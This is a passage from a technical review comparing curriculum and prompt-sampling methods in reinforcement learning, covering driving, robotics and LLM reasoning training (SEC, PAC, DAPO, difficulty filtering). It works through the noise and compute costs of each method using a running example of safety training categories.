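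Mei and colleagues also report needing 40.6% fewer training steps, but this compares their whole system with an older generator that used random sampling. With the same generator, predictor-based sampling brought the normal-traffic crash rate below 16% after 564,274 steps, 19% fewer than the 692,842 needed with random sampling. Neither percentage accounts for the simulations run beforehand to train the predictor.

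The samplers also affect which scenes exist, because each new variant starts from a scene the sampler picked. Some of the gain could therefore come from generating better variants rather than choosing well among existing ones.

### Did old scores mislead the history-based sampler?

History-based sampling raised route completion in normal traffic by 2.7 percentage points over the static rule and left crashes essentially unchanged. But random sampling completed slightly more of the route than history-based sampling, with about the same crash rate, so the gain doesn't show that using past results helps a car make progress. It appears only because the static rule did worse than random. Perhaps training on scenes chosen for their complexity made the policy hesitant, although Mei and colleagues don't test this.

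Sampling by past results had no benefit over random sampling. Mei and colleagues blame stale scores, which the staleness term in prioritized level replay is meant to limit. Their settings make this plausible. In the second half of training, when nine in ten episodes create a new variant, an even draw would keep each variant in the library for about 2,000 episodes, or somewhat under 200,000 steps, while the predictor updates its estimates every 25,000 steps.

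The same arithmetic suggests another explanation. If variants were drawn evenly, only about one in ten would get a second attempt before the library dropped it. If the history-based sampler scores each variant separately, most scores rest on a single pass or failure, which would be a poor estimate even if it were recent. The predictor can pool evidence from similar scenes, so it addresses both outdated scores and too few attempts. Separating these two effects would require an experiment that delays the predictor's updates or gives the history-based sampler several recent attempts per scene.

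Stored scores can work when training revisits scenes often enough. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) used prioritized level replay, including its staleness term, in a simulator that runs hundreds of traffic scenes in parallel. The policy reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than under uniform sampling, and in 77% less time. The basic success rate is the share of vehicles that reach their goals, so this is mainly evidence about learning to drive rather than avoiding crashes.

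### An earlier test with fresh failures

*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a comparison that helps with the staleness question. Its method, CLIC, uses a library of 65,494 highway scenarios in which up to four other vehicles try to cause an accident. In each of ten rounds, the current policy drives 4,096 randomly chosen scenarios. A network learns from the results to predict crashes, then scores every scenario in the library. CLIC draws 128 scenarios in proportion to their predicted crash probability, and the policy trains on each ten times.

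One of the baselines skips the predictor and trains only on scenarios that the policy has just failed. Its scores are never stale. Niu and colleagues tested every method on the full library with five seeds, and reported separate results for the scenarios that the policy had failed and passed before training:

| Training scenarios | Success overall | Success on scenarios failed before training | Success on scenarios passed before training |
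|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.35% ± 2.73 | 55.5% ± 4.6 | 87.4% ± 2.9 |
| Half random, half fresh failures | 76.40% ± 1.09 | 58.4% ± 2.4 | 87.2% ± 1.5 |
| Fresh failures only | 77.53% ± 2.47 | 60.3% ± 3.8 | 87.9% ± 2.3 |
| CLIC | 79.76% ± 1.67 | 62.3% ± 3.1 | 90.3% ± 1.6 |

Fresh failures gave about half of CLIC's gain over random sampling. If staleness were the only problem with using past results, fresh failures should do about as well as the predictor. But the gap between the two methods is uncertain. Five variants of CLIC, with small changes to the predictor or to how much the policy explores, scored between 76.5% and 78.8%, and Niu and colleagues had tuned the main version's exploration setting by experiment. All five variants scored higher than random sampling, but not all scored higher than fresh failures.

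The separate results are closer to a test of weak risk categories than the worst-level tests in robot navigation are, because they follow the same initially failed scenarios to the end of training. Compared with random sampling, CLIC raised success by 6.8 percentage points on those scenarios and by 2.9 points on the ones the policy had passed before training, so it helped the weak group more without hurting the strong group. The baseline trained only on failures did no worse than random sampling on easy scenarios, although Niu and colleagues suggest that such training makes a policy forget them.

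However, the scenarios are grouped by difficulty rather than by kind of hazard, so a rare type of crash could still have been neglected. The test scenarios also come from the library used for training, though the policy trained on at most 1,280 of them, about 2%. CLIC runs 4,096 measurement drives per round on top of 1,280 training drives. This was practical in a highway simulator, where training still took 83% of the running time, but it would be much less practical for a language-model agent.

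### Failure rate and gradient size

Even a perfect crash predictor might not identify the most useful scenarios. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, make this argument about robots, extending a method from driving research. Suppose a trainer wants the average gradient over a target mixture P but draws scenarios from another distribution q. Multiplying the gradient g(s) of each sampled scenario by

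w(s) = P(s) / q(s)

keeps the average correct, provided that q gives every scenario in P some chance of selection. The choice of q then affects only the noise in the estimate. Its variance is

Σₛ P(s)² ‖g(s)‖² / q(s) − ‖ḡ‖²

where ḡ is the average gradient under P. The variance is smallest when

q(s) ∝ P(s) ‖g(s)‖

so the ideal sampler favours scenarios with large gradients, whatever their failure rates. A crash that no policy could avoid has a failure rate of 1, but changing the policy can't reduce it, so its failure-risk gradient is zero. A near miss counts as a success and may still have a large gradient when a policy learns by imitating expert actions.

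A simple model connects this to learnability. If the pass rate p is a logistic function of a single skill parameter, its gradient with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p). Categories A, B and C would then have the same relative priorities as under learnability. But D and E have true gradients of zero, because nothing the agent does changes the verdict. An ideal gradient-based sampler would therefore avoid the coin-tossing judge in E, which gets high priority under learnability. In practice, the sampler would have to estimate the gradient from a few attempts, and random rewards can make that estimate large.

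He et al. don't measure gradient sizes either. They use a predicted failure score to find failures the policy might be able to avoid, and acknowledge that they are assuming the score is connected to gradients. The driving research they build on also uses near misses. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) quotes Henry Liu, a leader of that work, as saying that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulation and that training works better with both. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance but doesn't compare sampling rules.

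### Correcting for the shifted draw

In the running example, an even target gives each category 20%, while failure-proportional sampling gives A about 1.7% and C about 31%. The correction multiplies A's gradients by about 12 and C's by about 0.66. C then counts no more on average than it would under the even mixture, but its gradient estimate is less noisy because it comes from more episodes. This suits a developer who wants to study weak categories closely without changing the overall objective. A developer who wants C to matter more than the others would have to leave at least part of the shift uncorrected.

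Large weights that depend on a few episodes make training unstable. He and colleagues limit the weights by drawing some scenarios from the original distribution, which sets a minimum rate at which each scenario is sampled. If a fifth of the draws in the example came from the even mixture, A's weight would fall from about 12 to 3.7.

They apply the correction by resampling the scenarios they have already collected, which restores the target mixture only approximately. Resampling can repeat the few ordinary scenarios in the collection but can't recover the variety of those the sampler never picked. A small classification experiment shows the effect of losing variety. Two training sets had the same number of ordinary and critical examples, but the first covered ten critical regions and one ordinary region, while the second did the reverse. On the nine critical regions that only the first set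 covered, training on the first set gave 77.2% accuracy and training on the second gave 45.4%. On ordinary examples, the accuracies were 70.8% and 92.4%, respectively.

The robot experiments had mixed results. In ManiSkill, a simulator for manipulation tasks, the average failure rate after 12 rounds was 2.34% with risk-guided collection and resampling, compared with 3.36% with random collection. In LIBERO, a set of tasks for robots that follow language instructions, the original policy failed 1.87% of the time, compared with 1.82% after training on random demonstrations and 2.13% after training on risk-selected ones. He and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 1.40% by keeping a frozen copy of the original policy and using the policy trained on risk-selected demonstrations only when the predicted risk was high.

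## Following learning progress across task categories

A failure rate shows how often the agent fails a category but not whether training is helping. In the running example, C may improve with training but D can't. A sampler could instead compare each category's score with its score a short time ago, and give more episodes to the categories where the score has changed. Researchers call this change "learning progress". It is zero in D, and zero apart from noise in E.

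### Practising where the score is moving

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a sampler built on this idea. The "Student" is the model in training, and the "Teacher" is a program that chooses its next task. The Teacher treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines (arms) with unknown payoffs and must divide a limited number of pulls between testing the machines and playing the best one so far. Each task is an arm, training on the task is a pull, and the payoff is the change in the Student's score since it last practised that task.

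These payoffs drift. A task pays nothing while it is too hard, pays well while the Student is learning it, and stops paying once the Student has mastered it. The sampler also causes some of the drift, as McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, point out, because training on one kind of problem changes the model's results on related ones. A plain average of past payoffs would soon be out of date, so the Teacher gives recent ones more weight:

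Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

where r is the latest change in score and Q is the running estimate. Matiisen and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a payoff loses half its weight after about seven further updates.

The Teacher ranks tasks by the absolute value of Q, so a task gets more practice when its score falls, just as it does when its score rises. A falling score usually means that the Student is forgetting the task. If A's score in the running example drops from 0.95 to 0.80 while the other categories' scores stay the same, A has the largest change and, apart from noise, gets most of the samples. Under failure-proportional sampling, the same drop would raise A's share only from 2% to about 6%.

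Matiisen and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the change. One fits a line through the last ten scores. Another stores the last ten changes for each task, draws one at random for each task, and picks the task whose drawn change is largest in absolute value. This method most often picks tasks whose scores have recently changed a lot, but it can also pick a task whose scores have changed less. The batch version spreads 10% of each batch evenly over all the tasks. With five categories, each would get at least 2%, or about five episodes in a batch of 256. A category that gets only this minimum would need about six updates to collect 32 episodes, so the sampler could be slow to detect forgetting in A.

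In the first experiment, a small recurrent network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. The Teacher took its scores from a separate validation set that covered every task, so it could detect forgetting in tasks the network wasn't being trained on. This takes little compute when checking an answer requires one pass through a small network, but a safety developer would have to run extra episodes. The methods that ranked tasks by absolute change in score needed fewer steps to reach 99% accuracy than uniform sampling or the best hand-designed schedule. Using the absolute value helped almost all the methods. But when the lengths of the two numbers could vary separately, uniform sampling was competitive.

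In the second experiment, an agent in the video game Minecraft learned to cross up to four rooms separated by lava and walls. It made no progress when it trained only on the hardest maze, and slow progress when it trained evenly on all five types of maze. With the Teacher it did about as well as with a hand-designed schedule. The weakest task therefore improved faster than under a fixed mixture, but Matiisen and colleagues ran each method only three times and discarded some failed runs. The easier mazes also taught skills that the hardest one required, whereas learning to refuse a harmful request probably helps an agent much less in learning to ask for confirmation before deleting a file.

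Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020), in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, found two problems with sampling tasks by learning progress. They trained an agent on three tasks of increasing difficulty that involved unlocking a door. At first the agent scored zero on all three, so learning progress didn't distinguish them, and the sampler spent 66% of training on the two harder tasks, which the agent couldn't yet start to learn. Later it spent 90% of training on the two easier tasks after the agent had already learned them, because small changes in their scores still counted as more progress than the hardest task's score, which was stuck at zero.

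Their alternative favours tasks that the agent hasn't mastered but whose prerequisites it has. In a set of six maze tasks, the median agent trained by learning progress scored close to zero on the three hardest after 10 million steps. With the alternative, at least three quarters of the agents scored above 0.8 after 6 million steps. However, someone has to order the tasks first, and risk categories have no obvious order. C in the running example could suffer from both problems. As long as its pass rate stays at 0.10, a learning-progress sampler would give it little weight.

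### Self-Evolving Curriculum measures current difficulty

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, applied a bandit over categories to language models trained with GRPO. Their method, SEC, uses the same running update as the Teacher but a different payoff. For each category in a batch, it takes the mean absolute advantage, which is the average size of the attempts' advantages regardless of sign. A category with large advantages should move the model further. SEC then draws each category c with probability

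P(c) = exp(Q(c)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(c′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all categories. This rule is called a softmax. The temperature, τ, controls how evenly the sampler divides its draws, and every category keeps some chance of selection.

With pass/fail rewards, the payoff has a simple form. At pass rate p, the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). An attempt passes with probability p and then has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). It fails with probability 1 − p and then has an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)). The mean absolute advantage is therefore

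p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

SEC's payoff is 1 at p = 0.50, 0.6 at p = 0.10, and zero when all attempts pass or all fail. It depends only on the current pass rate, so a category rising through 0.50 has the same payoff as one stuck there. SEC therefore measures difficulty rather than learning progress. The payoff is twice the square root of learnability, so it ranks categories in the same order but with smaller relative differences. In practice, the average payoff is lower because all attempts pass or all fail in some small groups. At a true pass rate of 0.10, the average for groups of eight is about 0.42, not 0.6.

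Partial credit can distort this payoff. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the correct format in three of their four experiments. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong but four have the right format, dividing by the standard deviation raises the mean absolute advantage to 1, the maximum. A problem the model never solves can therefore have the same payoff as one it solves half the time. Checklist rewards for safety could have the same effect.

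In the main experiments, each category was one difficulty level of a single kind of problem. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Three of the problem types were Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC-1D (infer the rule that transforms a string of digits). The models trained on three levels, and a fourth, harder level served as a test. Chen and colleagues compared SEC with random sampling and with a fixed order from easy to hard:

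| Hardest level | Model | Random | Easy to hard | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 3B | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% |
| Zebra | 3B | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| ARC-1D | 3B | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% |
| Countdown | 7B | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra | 7B | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 7B | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |

SEC was clearly ahead with the smaller model but did worse than random sampling on two of the three puzzles with the larger one. In mathematics, accuracy on the AIME24 competition problems rose from 7.5% to 10.0% for the smaller model and from 13.8% to 17.5% for the larger one. The test has only 30 problems, so each gain is about one more correct answer.

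Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to training over risk categories. They trained the smaller model on a mix of all three puzzles, which gave nine categories. Under random sampling, ARC-1D was the weakest puzzle, with 38.0% on the levels used in training and 25.1% on the harder level. SEC raised these scores to 41.8% and 32.7%. ARC-1D also had the largest gain on the harder level, at 7.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for Zebra and 1 for Countdown, the strongest puzzle.

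### PAC adds a progress term

A large update doesn't always improve the model. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, published in August, therefore combine SEC's payoff with a measure of recent improvement:

u = (1 + s) · a

Here a is the category's mean absolute advantage over the last 16 updates, and s is the slope of a line fitted to the category's mean reward over the same updates, divided by the sum of all the categories' absolute slopes. Since s lies between −1 and 1, the progress term can at most double the payoff or reduce it to zero.

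PAC keeps the sign of the slope, so it could respond badly to forgetting. If A's score were falling while every other category's score stayed flat, s would be close to −1 and A would lose almost its entire payoff just when the agent needed practice on it. Yu and colleagues don't test this case.

PAC chooses categories by Thompson sampling, which takes into account how uncertain each payoff estimate is:

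1. Keep a normal distribution for each category's payoff.
2. For each place in the batch, draw one value from every distribution and choose the category with the highest.
3. After the update, move each category's mean towards its observed payoff, with more weight if the category supplied more prompts.
4. Add a little variance to every distribution, so that the sampler never becomes certain.

The first 50 updates use an even mixture. With the settings Yu and colleagues chose, the standard deviation for a category that gets an even share settles at about 0.39. Payoffs often differ by less than that, so a category with a low payoff is still chosen in many draws.

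They tested PAC on the same three puzzles, again with nine categories, and on a mixture of mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Each batch had 256 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows each experiment's weakest task under random sampling. The last column gives the result of training a separate model on that task alone.

| Training mixture | Model | Weakest task | Random | SEC | PAC | Trained alone |
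|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 3B | ARC | 22.9% | 24.0% | 27.1% | 30.6% |
| Puzzles | 7B | Zebra | 29.4% | 30.4% | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Three domains | 7B | Code | 21.7% | 21.4% | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Three domains | 32B | Code | 24.7% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 28.0% |

The results are averages over three runs, mostly with standard deviations of 1 to 2 percentage points. PAC clearly helped the weakest task in only one of the four experiments. In the other three, training on that task alone gave a higher score, so the task still had room to improve. SEC's gain on ARC was much smaller here than the 7.6 points in Chen and colleagues' combined experiment.

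The averages look better than this. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PAC averaged 51.7% across the three domains, compared with 43.5% for random sampling. All the gain came from logic, the strongest domain, where accuracy rose from 64.0% to 88.8%. SEC's average rose to 47.2% even though its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, fell from 72.7% to 53.5%. Unlike the weights in Multi-Task GRPO, neither method favours a category because it is weak.

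It is also unclear how much the progress term contributed. Yu and colleagues report that removing it lowered the three-domain average from 51.7% to 47.2%. But the results without the term are identical to SEC's on every benchmark, even though this version should use Thompson sampling and SEC uses a softmax. The drop may therefore not be due to the progress term alone.

Yu and colleagues' record of the training run raises further doubts about the progress term. Logic puzzles made up about 60% of the sampled tasks between updates 51 and 200, then fell to about a quarter, which they attribute to this term. But the mean absolute advantage for logic also fell, from 0.60 to 0.15, ending at half the value for code and less than half the value for mathematics, so SEC's payoff would also have shifted practice away from logic. In the last 50 updates, s averaged only 0.02 to 0.05 in each domain, so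 on average it changed the payoffs very little. The absolute values of s across domains should add up to 1 at each update, so averages this low suggest that the slopes were mostly noise and kept changing sign.

### Actor-Curator scores each problem by the effect of the update

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, measure improvement for individual problems. After each update, they compare how likely the old and new models are to produce each attempt y. The payoff for a problem is based on the average of

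[π_new(y) / π_old(y)] · A(y)

over its attempts, where π is the probability of producing the attempt and A is its advantage. The payoff is high when the update has made better-than-average attempts more likely. A small language model, the curator, learns from these payoffs to score other problems, so the method needs no categories.

Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared the best accuracy reached within 100 updates:

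| Test | Uniform | SEC | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown | 41.0% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| Hard Zebra | 30.5% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Hard ARC | 19.5% | 18.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| AIME24 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

Actor-Curator did best on the hard puzzles, and its training took about 9% longer. SEC did worse than uniform sampling on every test except Countdown, so its benefits seem to depend heavily on the setup. The hard puzzles are a reasonable stand-in for weak categories, although the comparison uses each method's peak result rather than its final one.

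The payoff reuses the attempts that the model has just trained on, which is a weakness for safety training. In category E, the judge's verdicts are random, but the update would still make the attempts that passed more likely, so the payoff would be positive. Gu and colleagues recommend the method for domains with objectively verifiable rewards.

A sampler that ignores categories can also neglect rare types of problem. When McKenzie and colleagues ranked individual mathematics prompts by the variance of their rewards, the sampler chose common types disproportionately often. They then grouped prompts by how the model represents them internally, which led to rare types being sampled more, but no sampler did best on every benchmark. A safety developer who samples categories first avoids some of this imbalance, because prompts in a small category don't compete directly with those in a large one.

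### How much change 32 episodes can show

To measure learning progress directly, a sampler has to subtract one noisy pass rate from another. Suppose a category has a true pass rate of 0.50 and each reading uses 32 episodes, for example eight attempts at each of four scenarios. If the episodes are independent, each reading has a standard error of √(0.25/32), or about 0.088. The difference between two readings has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.125. Even if nothing has changed, the average size of the apparent change is

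0.125 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.10.

Suppose B really improves from 0.40 to 0.50 while E stays at 0.50. Noise alone gives E an average apparent change as large as B's true improvement. Noise also raises the average size of B's apparent change to about 0.13, but E would still seem to have moved more than B in about four comparisons out of ten.

Averaging several signed changes before taking the absolute value helps, because E's rises and falls tend to cancel out. The sampler can still detect forgetting. The Teacher's running estimate works this way. The version that draws single changes from a buffer takes the absolute value of each one, so each random fall counts as progress.

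For a category that isn't changing, the average apparent change with n episodes per reading is approximately

2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)).

This is SEC's payoff divided by √(πn). If real progress is small compared with the noise, ranking categories by absolute change therefore gives nearly the same order as SEC. In the running example, a sampler that drew categories in proportion to either quantity would give these shares:

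| Category | p | SEC's payoff | Average apparent change from noise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful user requests | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 14% |
| B: prompt injection in tool output | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 33% |
| C: irreversible actions without confirmation | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 20% |
| D: the judge fails every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| E: the judge tosses a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 33% |

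C gets exactly what it would get under an even mixture, and E takes a third of the episodes.

Each reading would need about 200 episodes for a real change of 0.10 to be two standard errors above zero. With 256 episodes per update split evenly over five categories, each reading would take four updates. Differences between scenarios add more noise. If the agent always passes some of a category's scenarios and always fails the rest, eight attempts at each of four randomly chosen scenarios give only four independent results, and the standard error of the difference rises from 0.125 to 0.35. Testing the same scenarios in both readings would remove this extra noise, but the sampler would then have data on only those scenarios.

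A longer window also reduces noise. A line fitted through 16 readings of 32 episodes each estimates the total change across them with a standard error of about 0.07. But a long window includes results from a much older version of the agent. When Yu and colleagues varied PAC's window on the nine puzzle categories, average accuracy on the hardest level was 23.8% with four updates, 30.2% with 16 and 24.0% with 256. Random sampling, which does not adapt, reached 25.5%, higher than PAC with a window of four or 256 updates.

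These experiments had much better data than 32 episodes per reading would provide. An even split would give each category about 228 responses per update, and programs checked the answers exactly. Yu and colleagues didn't study safety tasks, and they note that noisier rewards may require a more robust way to estimate progress.

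## Filtering prompts by pass rate in reasoning training

Developers who train language models to solve math problems usually select individual prompts rather than categories of prompts. In difficulty filtering, the model attempts each prompt several times, and the trainer leaves the prompt out of the update if its pass rate falls outside a chosen range. A program usually checks the final answer against a known one, so these pass rates are more reliable than those from a safety judge.

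### Dropping unanimous groups

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source training system based on GRPO. During training, they saw a growing share of prompts reach a pass rate of 1. Each batch therefore had fewer groups that could change the model, and the gradient became noisier. Their solution, dynamic sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate 16 attempts at each.
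2. Discard every group whose attempts all pass or all fail.
3. Keep drawing prompts until there are 512 mixed groups.
4. Update the model on those groups.

Adding this step raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42% to 50%. It was the last of several changes to plain GRPO, which scored 30%, so the 8-point gain is its effect on top of the others.

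A group whose rollouts all get the same reward has no reward gradient, so the filter doesn't remove anything the model could have learned from. It also doesn't direct training towards weak categories. Each update averages over more groups with mixed rewards, but these come from each category in the same proportions as before.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such benefit. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy, and used more computation. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove correct responses within a group and keep the wrong ones. But DAPO's filter removes whole groups, so the paper may have tested a different method.

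### Balanced and skewed bands

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also drops groups of attempts that nearly all pass or nearly all fail. With a balanced band of pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8, a group of 16 attempts is kept if 4 to 12 of them pass. A skewed band removes only the easiest prompts or only the hardest.

Their theoretical argument starts from a common training objective, which rewards passes and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is the starting policy with each passing attempt made e^(1/β) times as likely relative to the failing ones. For a prompt with pass rate p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting policy and this best policy is

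D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues treat D as the amount the model can learn from the prompt, and claim that for any positive β

D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²).

The right-hand side is learnability divided by 2β².

The inequality doesn't hold for every β. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, D is 0.120, which is below the supposed lower bound of 0.125. The expression is a good approximation when β is large and the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. When β is small, D is closer to (1 − p)/β unless p is almost zero, so it mostly follows the failure rate. At β = 0.1, for example, D is 6.7 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.10 and 4.3 for one at 0.50.

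D also measures the distance to the best policy, from which we can infer little about how quickly the model would reach it with a few attempts per prompt. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the balanced band than the proof is.

Bae and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a small set of worked solutions, then applied GRPO with 16 attempts at each of 16 prompts per update. These are its average scores on five mathematics tests:

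| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Six skewed bands | 23.8% to 25.9% |

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6% with plain GRPO, 39.9% when the filter dropped only unanimous groups, and 41.8% when it kept only prompts with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7. The gain of up to 12% mentioned in the abstract seems to be the larger model's rise on the AMC competition problems, from 34.9% before reinforcement learning to 47.0% after it. Plain GRPO reached 42.2% on the same problems, so the filter accounts for 4.8 points of that rise.

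All five balanced bands beat plain GRPO, which is more convincing than any single result, but the smaller differences could be noise. One skewed band dropped only groups in which every attempt failed. This should barely hurt performance, yet the average was 1.4 points below plain GRPO. The model also earned rewards for format and language, so it may have learned something from groups of wrong answers. If it didn't, runs probably differ by about 1.4 points by chance, and the one-point gain from dropping all unanimous groups is weak evidence that dropping them helps.

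Measuring difficulty during training also seemed to help. Bae and colleagues' online filter scored 29.8% on average, compared with 28.4% when they applied the 0.2 to 0.8 band only once, before training, and used a larger model to estimate difficulty.

### Fewer updates can still mean more episodes

With the band from 0.4 to 0.6, the smaller model exceeded plain GRPO's best validation result in fewer than half as many updates and in less wall-clock time. But a narrow band needs many more attempts to fill each batch, and Bae and colleagues found that this could make the full training run longer. Much of the waste is due to chance. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.50 gets 7, 8 or 9 passes in 16 attempts only 55% of the time, so the filter rejects nearly half of the groups from prompts it is meant to keep.

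The table below shows this drawback in the running example, with an even mixture of the five categories and groups of eight. At this group size, the band from 0.2 to 0.8 keeps groups with two to six passes.

| | No filter | Unanimous groups dropped | Band from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes generated per update | 256 | 443 | 609 |
| Mixed groups used per update | 18.5 | 32 | 32 |
| Episodes per mixed group used | 13.8 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

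Dropping unanimous groups gives each update more to learn from, but the trainer still runs the same number of episodes for each useful group. The band raises that number because the trainer discards some mixed groups too. Even if the band halved the number of updates, training would use 19% more episodes than plain GRPO. Checking a claim that filtering makes training twice as fast therefore requires counting all episodes, including the discarded ones.

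*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling left the overall training time about the same, but gives no total for the discarded attempts. It says training time barely changed because generation time depends mostly on the longest responses, so some extra attempts add little time when they run in parallel. They may add more in safety training for agents, which can take dozens of steps with slow tools. *CurES* criticises narrow pass-rate filters for wasting computation, and considers how many attempts each prompt should get as well as which prompts to choose.

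### Choosing prompts before generating attempts

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, avoid discarding attempts by deciding in advance which prompts to use. Their method, SPO, keeps a running estimate v̂ of each prompt's pass rate, and the model attempts each drawn prompt once. The trainer computes the advantage as the reward minus v̂, then normalises the advantages over the whole batch. The estimate gives old results less weight the more the model has changed since it last attempted the prompt.

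SPO draws each prompt with a probability proportional to

√(v̂(1 − v̂)) + 0.05

The square root is half of SEC's payoff for large groups, so it also favours pass rates near one half. The extra 0.05 keeps every prompt in use. The weight is 0.05 for a prompt the model always passes or always fails and 0.55 for one it passes half the time, so SPO draws the second kind eleven times as often.

If every scenario in the running example had its category's pass rate and the categories were equally large, A would get 15% of the draw, B and E 31% each, C 20% and D 3%. These soft weights avoid most of the episodes that failure-proportional sampling gives to D, but they leave C with the same share as an even mixture and still favour E, whose judge gives random verdicts.

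Xu and Ding used SPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python code. Its average score on five difficult mathematics tests was 3.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO. They attribute the gains to how SPO estimates and normalises advantages, so this result isn't evidence that the sampling weights help.

SPO also doesn't have to wait for a group of episodes to finish. Under GRPO, one slow episode can delay its whole group, and Xu and Ding cite agent sessions with more than 40 tool calls and up to 150,000 tokens of context. In their simulation of agent training with variable running times, removing groups made training up to 4.35 times as fast. This speedup would make SPO attractive for agents even if its sampling rule had no effect.

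### Kimi k1.5 samples by failure rate

In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model of the same name, the trainer tracks the success rate sᵢ of each individual problem and samples problem i with probability proportional to 1 − sᵢ, so the problems the model fails more often are drawn more often. The report says that this rule led to faster learning and better overall performance.

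The rule favours problems the model never solves, which contribute nothing to the reward part of Kimi's gradient, just as under GRPO. Training also uses a curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems, which partly addresses this. The Kimi report explains that an untrained model gets so few correct answers on very hard problems that attempting them early wastes computation.

The developers also checked that their programming problems were solvable. For each problem without ready-made tests, they generated 50 test cases and ran ten submissions known to be correct. They kept a test if at least seven submissions gave the same result, and kept the problem if at least nine submissions passed all the remaining tests. Of 1,000 sampled contest problems, 323 were included in the training set. For mathematics, they compared two models for judging answers, which were about 84% and 98.5% accurate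 in manual spot checks, and used the more accurate one.

These precautions matter more under failure-proportional sampling than under a fixed mixture, because a problem that the judge wrongly fails keeps getting sampled, as unsolvable levels did in robot navigation. A safety developer who copies the Kimi rule would probably need to copy the checks too.

### Medium difficulty isn't always best

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether a model should train on medium-difficulty problems throughout. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with eight attempts per problem. One filter always kept problems with three to five passes. A staged version started with easier problems and moved to a harder band when progress stopped. A static curriculum ordered the problems from easy to hard before training and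 never updated the order.

| Training method | Test accuracy over three runs |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.44% ± 0.26 |
| Static order, easy to hard | 65.22% ± 0.22 |
| Always 3 to 5 passes | 64.49% ± 0.24 |
| Staged, after the band with 2 to 4 passes | 65.91% ± 0.77 |
| Staged, after the band with 1 to 3 passes | 64.05% ± 0.53 |

The fixed medium band did no better than plain GRPO. The static order beat it in all three runs, even though the original difficulty estimates were out of date. After 5,500 steps, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 0.56, up from 0.40 at the start. A curriculum that adapts to the current model is therefore not necessarily better than a fixed one.

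The staged filter did best, but most of its lead over the static order came from one run. The lead is still somewhat more credible than it looks, because Li and colleagues chose the staged filter's checkpoint using separate problems, but for the other three methods they used the best test score from any point in training.

The decline in the last band suggests that training on weak safety categories could make a model worse. Almost all mixed groups from a scenario with a pass rate of 0.10, like those in category C, contain one to three passes. Training only on groups like these made the mathematics model worse in all three runs. A safety mixture would normally also include easier scenarios, so the damage might be smaller.

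It isn't clear why a medium band helped Bae and colleagues but not Li and colleagues. One difference is that Bae and colleagues refilled every batch after filtering. The training settings in the GSM8K experiment suggest that it used one problem per step, so the filter would have skipped steps without making the remaining ones more informative. GSM8K was also fairly easy for the model, which passed 66% of attempts before training.

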